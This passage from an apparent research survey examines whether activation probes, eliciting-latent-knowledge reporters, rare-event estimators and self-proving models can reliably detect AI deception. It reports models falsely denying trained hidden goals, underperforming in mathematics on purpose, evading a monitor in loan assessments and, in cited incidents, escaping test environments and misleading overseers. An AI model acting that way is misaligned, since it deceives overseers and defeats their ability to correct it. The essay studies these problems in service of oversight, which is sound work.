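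To establish what a model believed, researchers in one test asked it each multiple-choice question ten times and kept only the questions it always answered the same way. They then added a hint towards a different answer and sampled the model until they had one reply that kept the original answer and one that followed the hint. Both replies came from the same prompt, so the presence of the hint could not distinguish them. In Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the most flexible probe separated the replies almost perfectly. So did the model's preference between yes and no when it was asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint.

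Another test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. The researchers kept only answers that a judge model rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which made the task easier than it would be in ordinary use.

The hidden-goal test is closest to the concern in case B. In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. The researchers removed the models' reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. A probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the false ones with a 3% false-alarm rate. A monitor that read only the visible denials could not have done this. A general difference between the two models might explain part of the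 separation, but a second comparison reduces this worry because it compared each model's false denials of its own goal with the same model's honest denials of goals it didn't have.

Results varied widely across the eight models in that second comparison. The table gives recall at a threshold that flagged no more than 2% of each model's honest denials. "Self-report" is how strongly the model favours admitting over denying when asked whether it responded truthfully.

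| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | False denials caught by the probe | False denials caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud provider | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers requests towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Gives some users uncritical praise | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
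| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms in mathematics | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

The median AUROC was 0.91 for both methods, but median recall was 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report. An overseer who had tested only the model that promotes a cloud provider would expect the probe to miss about 6% of false denials, but it missed about 60% for the median model.

A probe that misses 60% of false denials could still expose a model if overseers repeatedly ask the model about the right goal. For seven of the eight models, the probe flagged between 17% and 94% of false denials, well above the 2% allowed for honest ones. For the model that underperformed in mathematics, it flagged only 5%, which is much harder to distinguish from 2%.

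These results are much better than those of *Did you lie?*, which supplied seven of the eight models and found probes ineffective on them. They also show that training on lies visible in a transcript can help detect lies that aren't. Hopkins and colleagues had found much weaker transfer, but their study is hard to compare with *Telling FIBS*, which used more training data, newer models, and probes on activations instead of models fine-tuned to answer questions about lies. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time to find out which caused the difference.

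Only 5.5% of the dataset's transcripts include a model's reasoning, and most use fairly simple or artificial settings. It is also less clear how much the probes add, because in several of the hidden-goal tests, asking the model and reading its output probabilities worked at least as well as reading its activations.

### What more varied data can fix

Varied data can fix aliasing if it includes cases where truth and the competing feature disagree. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can't classify them all correctly just by detecting whether a city belongs to a country. Adding more affirmative statements alone wouldn't stop the probe from learning the wrong feature. This may be one reason Hopkins and colleagues gained nothing from combining datasets, although they didn't test that explanation.

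More varied test data also gives overseers an error rate for each kind of case, so they can see when a small group has a high error rate even if the average is low. They can then calculate what the overall error rate would be if one kind became more common. Adding a new kind of case to the test gives them an estimate where they had none.

To learn how a readout handles new kinds of lie, researchers have to keep whole kinds out of training. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their domains, then tested it on held-out examples from those same domains. The result shows that one probe can handle every kind of lie in the study, but it might still fail on a new kind. Ying and colleagues warn that "coverage is never guaranteed". The hidden-goal results in *Telling FIBS* are better evidence of transfer, since the training data didn't include those models' false denials. However, they cover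 only eight hidden behaviours, all chosen by researchers.

Even very broad data can fail to distinguish a readout of the model's beliefs from a readout of a human judge's conclusions. The two usually agree on questions that people can answer correctly, so adding more of those questions will rarely separate them. Researchers can separate them to some extent by withholding information from the judge, much as *Telling FIBS* does when it tests for goals that a reader of the transcript could not identify. The researchers in that study still knew the goals, because they or their colleagues had trained the models to have them. For a fact that no researcher knows, there would be no label to score the readout against.

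## What a worst-case guarantee would require

Overseers can't measure how often a readout is wrong about facts nobody can check. They could still rely on it if they had an argument that it gives the right answer in every case of a stated kind, including cases they never tested. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask for this kind of guarantee. By their standard, a way of training a readout fails if someone can describe one coherent and possible case, however unlikely, in which the model knows the answer to a question and the readout misstates it.

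"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the search for a method as a game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker tries to describe a case where it fails. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that the readout's answer is plainly wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong. The question is usually about something concrete, such as whether a diamond is in a room, so that the two sides don't argue over definitions.

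### The diamond in the vault

The main example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault with many sensors and mechanical devices. The vault's owners can watch the room through a camera but can't follow most of what the system does. A predictor inside the system takes the recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would come next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then checks the predictions for many action sequences and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage the second model rates as good.

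Some sequences produce good footage by keeping the diamond safe, and others by swapping it for a fake or interfering with the camera. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to take the interference into account. So the owners add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

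Researchers train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer tell what happened.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. To define the two precisely, they assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The predictor might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. People use a simpler network, with a single variable for the diamond's location and values such as "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack".

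The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and reports which of the human locations that point belongs to. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two reporters answer the question about the pedestal like this:

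| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after faking the camera's picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with reliable labels. Training minimises a loss, which adds up the reporter's errors over all the labelled cases:

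loss = Σ error(reporter's answer, human label).

The two reporters give the same answer in every labelled case, so their losses are equal, and adding another million cases of the same kind would keep them equal. But if people mislabel a case because the footage fooled them, the human simulator copies their mistake and gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

The aliasing problem from the previous section is much harder to fix here, because separating these two reporters requires correct labels for cases that people get wrong.

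### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Some labelled cases can distinguish a reporter that simulates a human observer from a direct translator, which reports what the model knows. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage with what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

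The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more careful person, one who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter passes every test a human operator can devise, but it fails if a stronger AI exploits something no human knows, such as an effect in the camera's transistors that corrupts its memory. The hidden-goal tests in *Telling FIBS* resemble the operator's trick, so success on them is evidence that a readout isn't simulating a reader of the transcript. It is weaker evidence that the readout isn't simulating someone as well informed as the researchers.

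Christiano and colleagues also consider giving people AI assistants that help them understand more of what the predictor understands. They object that training by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce the loss) may acquire some knowledge with far less computing power than any process of explanation would need. Overseers might then need much more computing power to understand a model than its developer needed to train it.

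Better labels are therefore not enough, and the alternative is to make training favour the direct translator even when both reporters fit the labels. One idea is to penalise complexity. The direct translator might be simpler, because it needs only a way to look up each concept, while the human simulator has to contain a full model of human reasoning. But this advantage can disappear as the predictor grows. The human simulator stays about the same size, while the translation may become more complicated with every layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and human ones. A penalty that favours the direct translator in a small model could therefore favour the human simulator in a large one, which is the case overseers care about most.

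Another idea is to make the reporter rely only on the predictor's early results. The predictor has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show, so this reporter might have to report what happens to the diamond. The breaker describes a robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to answer early can therefore answer sooner by reporting what people will believe.

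In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ways to elicit a model's latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and awarded prizes to 32 of them, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win by surviving every counterexample the organisers had already listed, but they found new counterexamples to the main families of winning ideas.

One winning proposal was to require continuity by penalising abrupt changes in the answers. For example, a thief might put a fake picture in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the picture goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so the direct translator would describe them in almost the same way. The human simulator would report nine thefts and then report that the diamond was safe. The penalty should therefore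 favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting "not" is a small change to a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an accurate translation would also change abruptly.

The penalties may still be useful despite these counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues thought that a penalty on computing time might work with a clever enough choice of training data, and that several of their ideas would belong in a practical attempt. But no argument shows that any of the methods works in every case.

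### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this informal argument into a proof. It describes training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and that labels some variables as an agent's decisions and others as its rewards. In the paper's setting, an agent answers a question about some variable Y, such as whether a program is correct. An evaluator forms its best guess about Y and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answer matches that guess, and 0 otherwise.

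An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes an honest call that is not truthful. An agent is robustly capable over a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each of them. An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. The term generalizes "human simulator" to include any evaluator, even an automated one.

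The first result is that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the agent, given what it observes, should expect the evaluator to give one answer and the truth to be another.

Suppose that 1% of programs contain a subtle memory fault that the agent can recognise, and that a human reviewer passes 90% of those programs as correct. The reviewer makes no other mistakes. When the agent sees such a program, its expected reward is 0.1 for saying "faulty" and 0.9 for saying "correct". The policy with the highest reward is therefore to call these programs correct while believing they are faulty.

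Now suppose that the reviewer has no such blind spot but misjudges a random 5% of all programs. Saying "faulty" about a faulty program now earns 0.95 on average, so honest answers earn the most. The first reviewer misjudges only 0.9% of programs but rewards dishonesty, while the second misjudges 5% and rewards honesty. Overseers who use human labels to train a readout should worry less about how many labels are wrong than about whether the errors follow a pattern that the readout could learn.

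The second result applies even if the evaluator judges every training case correctly, as long as it would err under some conditions that training doesn't include. The proof compares the goal of saying what is true with the goal of saying what the evaluator believes. During training, the evaluator always believes the truth, so both goals lead to the same answers and rewards. Under the new conditions, the evaluator is sometimes wrong, and in those cases the two goals lead to different answers. An agent that always pursues the second goal is therefore robustly capable in training but dishonest afterwards. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce this one.

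The theorem rules out a guarantee, which is less than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't give a probability for the bad outcome, and the same training could also produce an honest agent. The result depends mainly on the premise of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. Real training procedures presumably favour some solutions over others, and the theorem would not apply to a strategy that developers could show favours the honest agent. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues examined were attempts to build such a strategy.

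The theorem covers feedback that depends only on an agent's behaviour, not methods that use a model's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. But reading activations doesn't solve the problem by itself. The reporter in the vault example reads the predictor's internal calculations and can still be a human simulator, because people supply its labels. The internals help only if overseers can use them to tell a human simulator from an honest reporter.

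Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers think in terms of the same variables. A very capable system might have no variable that corresponds to the one in the question, in which case it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Relaxing this assumption would probably make the problem harder. Further conditions on the first result exclude cases where the agent's answer changes the world other than through its reward. The result also applies only to agents that earn the maximum reward. Real models earn less, so the proof shows the direction in which training pushes them but not how far they will move.

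### Why testing cannot reach very low error rates

Heavy testing can't replace a proof that a readout is reliable when the error rate must be very low, even for facts with known answers. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a million, the zero-failure bound requires about 3 million independent trials without an error. If a person needed ten minutes to establish the right answer for each trial, that would take about 250 years of full-time work.

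Case B needs a miss rate of 1.8%, which is far less demanding than a rate near one in a million. The stricter rate matters when a readout guards a very large number of actions and a single miss could be disastrous. Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software, where the usual target for catastrophic failures was one in a billion hours of flight (about 114,000 years). Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate such rates.

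Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record implies about the future. The same reasoning works for a readout. Suppose overseers start by treating every error rate p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then see m trials without an error. The probability that the next k trials are also free of errors is

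∫(1 − p)^(m+k) dp / ∫(1 − p)^m dp = (m + 1)/(m + k + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If k equals m, this is about one half. After 3 million clean trials, overseers have only about an even chance of getting through the next 3 million uses without an error. To be 99% sure, they would need a test about 99 times as long as the period of use. A more optimistic starting assumption would improve these figures, but then the confidence would come from the assumption and not from the test.

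Combining readouts doesn't avoid the problem. Two readouts that each err once in 1,000 cases would err together once in a million cases if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli considered the same proposal for separately written versions of a program, and objected that experiments could not establish independence at such low rates. Checking that two readouts err together no more than once in a million cases takes the same 3 million trials as checking a single readout for that error rate.

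Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets a specification for every input. A similar proof for a readout would require a specification of what it means for a model to believe something, written in terms of the model's activations. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge, only informal signs of it. Friedl and colleagues define honesty formally, but they take the agent's beliefs as given.

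### Estimating failures too rare to find

Another approach is to estimate the probability of a failure without first observing one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a setup in which a model M receives inputs from a known distribution, and a detector C returns 1 if the model's output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate the probability that C returns 1, even when that probability is so small that billions of samples might contain no catastrophic output.

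The estimate would come from the network's structure, so nobody would have to find an input that triggers an alarm. Suppose that C raises an alarm only if the output has 20 particular features at once, and each feature appears in one output in 100. If the features were independent, the probability of an alarm would be (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. The method could also expose a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. Such a model would occasionally misjudge its situation, so it would have a higher probability of catastrophe than a harmless model, even if testers never caught it.

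The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarises Wu and Hilton's tests of several estimators on a much simpler problem, estimating how often a small language model with one, two or four layers would choose a particular next token. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had first measured with a very large number of samples. Each estimator got a computing budget equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

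Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) its probability under the new distribution, the estimate is the average over the samples of

(p(x)/q(x)) × (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not).

Suppose an event occurs on one input in 10 million, and the new distribution makes each input that causes it 100,000 times as common. A run of 65,000 samples would then contain about 650 events, each with a weight of 1/100,000, and the average would be one in 10 million. But a suitable distribution is hard to find. Some models might behave badly only on inputs that are practically impossible to find, and importance sampling would then give an estimate of zero.

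Wu and Hilton therefore also tested methods that work from activations. One splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, as if they were independent. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than a simple baseline. The Alignment Research Center still prefers working from activations because it doesn't depend on finding an input that makes the model fail.

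In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) work with the same range of probabilities and report that importance sampling over inputs often finds no example of the rarest events and so estimates their probability as zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate it. An overseer could easily mistake an estimate of zero for evidence of safety. The earlier evaluation had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an overseer would not know in practice.

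The paper's new method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one activation in ten passes each stage, seven stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10 million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the new method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. The new method also relies on a fitted model of typical activations, and its estimates can be wrong if that model is wrong.

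*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies more realistic behaviour, though at higher probabilities. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five open models that had been through safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but to 74% at least once when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer from fewer samples, they altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording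 does not reliably predict the probability for another.

### Answers that come with a proof

The methods above estimate how often a model fails. A model could instead prove each answer to a separate verification algorithm, so that nobody has to trust the model. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call such models "self-proving" in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with at most a small probability, whatever the question and whatever the model outputs.

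One of their examples is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, along with the equation 6 = (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the right-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. These checks take only a few simple calculations, and it doesn't matter how the model found the answer.

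This guarantee holds in the worst case, even if the model is trying to deceive. The model may fail to prove some answers, but overseers can see when that happens and treat those answers as unresolved. Such a proof would be better than any readout for checking whether code meets a precise specification.

### What all of these methods need

All of these methods depend on something that can recognise a failure or check an answer.

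| Method | Where it has worked | How it recognises a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-token estimates (Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu) | Small models, probabilities from 10^−9 to 10^−5 | Checks which token the model chose |
| Estimates for harmful answers (Angell and colleagues) | Five open models, probabilities of about 10^−4 | Asks a judge model to score the answer |
| Self-proving models | Problems with an efficient verifier | Runs the verifier |

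A readout fails when it reports one thing while the model believes another. An estimator would need a function that returns 1 when this happens, and computing that function requires knowing what the model believes. If overseers already had a reliable way to learn this, they would use it as their readout.

A second readout could serve as the detector, but the estimate would measure how often the two readouts disagree. If both were human simulators, they would give the same answers about the stolen diamond, and the estimated failure rate would be zero. The judge in the study by Angell and colleagues has a milder form of this weakness. If it never recognises some kind of harmful answer, the estimate will leave out that kind no matter how many samples are taken. But the harm is visible in the text, so people can check the judge's work.

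Self-proving models have the same limitation. They need a verifier, and nobody has one for the claim that a model has no hidden goal, or for the claim that a diamond is still in the room when every sensor could be wrong.

The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't know how to build a suitable catastrophe detector. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine the stronger model's proposed action, with extra time and the ability to question the stronger model and run experiments. It also points out that the detector doesn't have to be good. If it caught even one act of tampering in a trillion, developers could estimate the model's probability of getting caught and train the model to reduce that probability. This addresses part of the problem, because a detector with a tiny chance of success is much easier to build than an accurate readout.

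A worst-case guarantee would require the detector to have some chance of catching every kind of tampering. If the stronger model knows that the weaker model can never recognise a certain kind, it can use that kind and look harmless. An estimator would have to work at probabilities of one in a trillion or lower, at least 1,000 times smaller than any in these experiments. Its inputs would also have to come from the right distribution. A model might wait for an event that it can foresee and its testers can't, and an estimate based on the testers' inputs would then miss the danger.

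### Whether the worst case matters in practice

Christiano and colleagues accept that the problems they study would arise only with very capable AI and "may never arise" at all, which is a fair objection to their worst-case standard. The breaker can choose a predictor of any size with any internal structure, and nobody has shown that real models resemble the ones in the counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since translating the predictor's knowledge may be the most natural way to answer. The hidden-goal results in *Telling FIBS* offer some support for this. Another objection is that a standard every known method fails doesn't help an overseer choose between two imperfect readouts.

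One reply is that overseers may get no warning. A readout that depends on people being able to follow what a model does could work well for years and then fail once they no longer can, perhaps too quickly for anyone to develop a replacement. The two reporters behave identically until then, so overseers can't tell from a good record which one they have.

A second reply is that a search can make rare failures common, as in the previous section's example of the 1,000 designs. In the vault example, the search may even favour them. Suppose only one plan in a million tampers with the camera undetectably, but its footage looks slightly better than the footage from plans that leave the camera alone. A procedure that picks the best-looking footage will choose that plan every time, and a human simulator would approve the choice.

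Studying the worst case is also useful in practice. Researchers can test an idea on paper much faster than they can run an experiment, and each counterexample gives them something to measure. The counterexample about complexity, for instance, gives them a reason to test whether a readout gets worse as models grow. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and Friedl and colleagues, writing in 2026, do not offer one. Overseers who have to decide about a model soon can't count on having a guarantee.

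Overseers may not need a worst-case guarantee for every decision. In case B, they can accept a miss rate of 1.8%, so they don't have to be certain which reporter they have. Suppose, for simplicity, that a direct translator would catch every concealing model and a human simulator would miss every one, because people can't detect this kind of concealment. The miss rate is then the probability that the reporter is a human simulator, so the overseers would have to be at least 98.2% sure that they have the direct translator.

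Tests on checkable questions can't give the overseers that confidence. Both reporters pass such tests equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a perfect score on any number of questions leaves the overseers no surer than before. They would need either evidence that would differ depending on which reporter they have, such as results from tests that withhold information from the human judge, or a well-supported argument about which reporter their training method favours.

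## Setting error tolerances when the true answers are unknown

The error rates discussed so far measure how often a readout disagrees with a reference label, the answer that a test treats as correct. For the facts that matter most to overseers, the labels may also be wrong. Overseers can still set a tolerance for the readout's errors on these facts, but the quality of the labels limits how low an error rate they can confirm.

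### What is true and what the model believes

Overseers may not know what is true, and they may not know what the model believes. These are separate problems. For example, if a model reviews a program and reports that it has no security hole, overseers may not know whether the report is correct or whether the model believes it.

| | The program is safe | The program has a hole |
|---|---|---|
| The model believes it is safe | Honest and correct | Honest mistake |
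| The model believes it has a hole | Knowing falsehood that happens to be true | Knowing falsehood |

A lie detector should flag both cases in the bottom row. If testers label each report by whether the program is really safe, they will count a correct flag in the bottom-left cell as a false alarm and a correct clean result in the top-right cell as a miss.

Overseers deciding whether to install the program need to know whether it is safe, but even a perfect readout of the model's beliefs would include its mistakes. If the model is mistaken 6% of the time and the readout misreports its belief 2% of the time, overseers could be misinformed about the program up to 8% of the time.

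With enough time and money, people can often find out what is true. For example, they can test whether a program is secure by paying experts to attack it for a month. But they have no similar way to settle what a model believes.

### Why beliefs are hard to label

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't yet test a deception detector properly because they lack examples they can confidently label as honest or strategically deceptive. Strategic deception here means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

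One difficulty is telling whether a model misleads strategically or by reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what they expect the opponent to conclude, and would act differently if that expectation changed. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications, which earned rewards for favouring applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to get around the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing that way. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

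Role-play is another source of doubt. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark that measures how often models lie, the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks whether some documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said they were, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and expression. MASK would label the reply dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher, a guess it rarely made for prompts from real users. This evidence is only suggestive, because the question itself may have made Gemini more suspicious than it was while playing the agent.

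A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. By contrast, when they told it to stop role-playing after a MASK prompt, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie, even though it contradicted the model's answers in other conversations.

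These problems are worse for models than for people. We can often work out what people believe from what they do because we have a fair idea of what they want. With a language model, we are uncertain about both its beliefs and its goals. In an ordinary chat, the model's only actions are its statements, so there may be no other behaviour to compare them with.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these difficulties and find all of them useful but incomplete. Researchers could look for knowing falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, as *Telling FIBS* does. They would then not need to establish the model's motive, but they would still need to establish what it believes. A model trained to give a wrong answer after a certain phrase may know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

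Researchers could also take labels from the model's written reasoning. A stated plan to deceive is usually clear evidence, but a model may deceive without writing the plan down. If researchers label every transcript without a stated plan as honest, they will mislabel those cases, and a detector that recognises only written plans would get a perfect score despite missing them.

A third workaround is to train a known belief into a model. Researchers would still have to check that the training worked, using the same kinds of evidence as for any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, checking becomes harder.

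Studying unstaged deception avoids artificial prompts, and agents' actions can contradict what they say. But natural cases have more possible explanations. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings at all. *Telling FIBS* cites several incidents from 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. Real examples are therefore less scarce now, but someone still has to establish what the agents believed.

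The remaining option is to build a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they object that overseers would have no way to show that it had worked, which they would need to do before taking a costly step such as pausing a deployment.

### Three routes to a belief label

*Telling FIBS* accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes something.

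| Route | Example | How the label could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the context | A tool reports that a test failed, and the model says it passed | The model may have overlooked or disbelieved the report |
| Neutral questioning | The model gives one answer when asked neutrally and another under pressure | The pressure may have changed its belief, or its answers may vary at random |
| Belief instilled by training | Researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and deny it | The model may have learned the denial as a reflex |

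Labels based on evidence in the context are the easiest to collect in bulk, because the same label works for any competent model. *Telling FIBS* estimates that 0.74% of the labels in its training data are wrong, with an interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. However, the researchers checked the labels against the judgments of another language model, Claude Fable 5, so the estimate leaves out any mistakes that the labels and Claude share. Such labels also cover only falsehoods that a careful reader could catch, and overseers have less need of a readout for those.

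Neutral questioning can reveal beliefs that don't appear in the transcript, but the result depends on how consistent the model's answers are. *Telling FIBS* keeps only questions that the model answers the same way ten times out of ten. At 95% confidence, passing this filter rules out only that the model answers differently more than 26% of the time. The model probably answers most of the remaining questions much more consistently than that, but some questions with inconsistent answers will pass.

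Hopkins and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested for sycophancy. They first counted an answer as sycophantic if it moved towards the user's opinion, but then found that adding an opinion sometimes changed the answer at random, in either direction. When they had GPT-5 review the labels, it changed about a quarter of them overall, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models judge a message differently when it appears to be their own. They write that they find it hard to trust "even our best labels".

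Labels based on training are better if the supposed belief also affects behaviour that the researchers did not train. *Did you lie?* tested this on models trained to believe that the user is a woman or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. One question asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", which requires a feminine or masculine ending. On questions like this, the models based on Qwen 3.5 used the intended gender 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 78%. An earlier model from another group, trained to treat the user as a woman, still assumed a man 23% of the time. Even a model that fully held the belief would not score 100%, because it could answer the questions without using that belief.

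This kind of check is also circular, as *Did you lie?* acknowledges. Establishing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method can already detect. *Did you lie?* used the models' written reasoning to confirm their beliefs and dropped any response whose reasoning did not show the belief. A judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.50 to 0.65 for the other detectors, partly because this selection favoured it. Lies that one method can detect may also be easier for other methods to detect, in which case all the measured error rates would be too low.

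The model trained to underperform in mathematics shows how a dispute over labels can affect a result. *Did you lie?* found that the two versions of this model mentioned underperforming in their reasoning on an average of 94% of new mathematics questions. *Telling FIBS* found that its probe could barely distinguish one version's false denials from its honest ones, and argued that the model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it directly. Both findings could be right, because a model might represent a plan while doing mathematics but not while answering a question about itself. But if researchers can question a label whenever it conflicts with a readout, they can explain away any miss. Overseers should decide what evidence would invalidate a label before they see the readout's results.

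### Standards for what counts as a belief

Overseers need some reason to think that a readout measures a model's beliefs at all before they ask how often it gets those beliefs wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling a model's internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

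Accuracy requires that the beliefs researchers decode from the representation are mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one would start with whether there are chairs in the room rather than with quantum computing. But accuracy alone can't rule out aliasing, where a probe tracks something that only coincides with truth on the sentences tested. In their earlier test of a published probing method, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, even if the probe had seen other negated sentences in training.

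Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result. Researchers can check this without knowing any true answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Coherence is a weak test on its own, because a readout that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

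Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that overseers can train a probe on statements about cities and use it on statements they can't check. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark had found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements. Ying and colleagues later found a signal that worked across every domain they studied, so the evidence is now more favourable.

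The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers could alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, then see whether it recommends a newspaper instead. Use is harder to test when nobody knows the model's goals, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would act on them differently.

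A representation of what people believe could probably meet Herrmann and Levinstein's first three standards about as well as a representation of what the model believes. It might even pass a simple test of use, since a model needs to know what people believe to predict what they will write. A more demanding test would check whether the model relies on the representation when it acts on something people are wrong about. Even with that test, meeting the standards would only give overseers better grounds for thinking that a readout tracks belief, and they still wouldn't know how often it is wrong.

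### What imperfect labels permit

Suppose a readout and a set of labels each give a yes-or-no answer about what a model believes. Let r be the readout's error rate and e the share of labels that are wrong. Testers can't observe r or e, only d, the share of cases where the readout and the label disagree.

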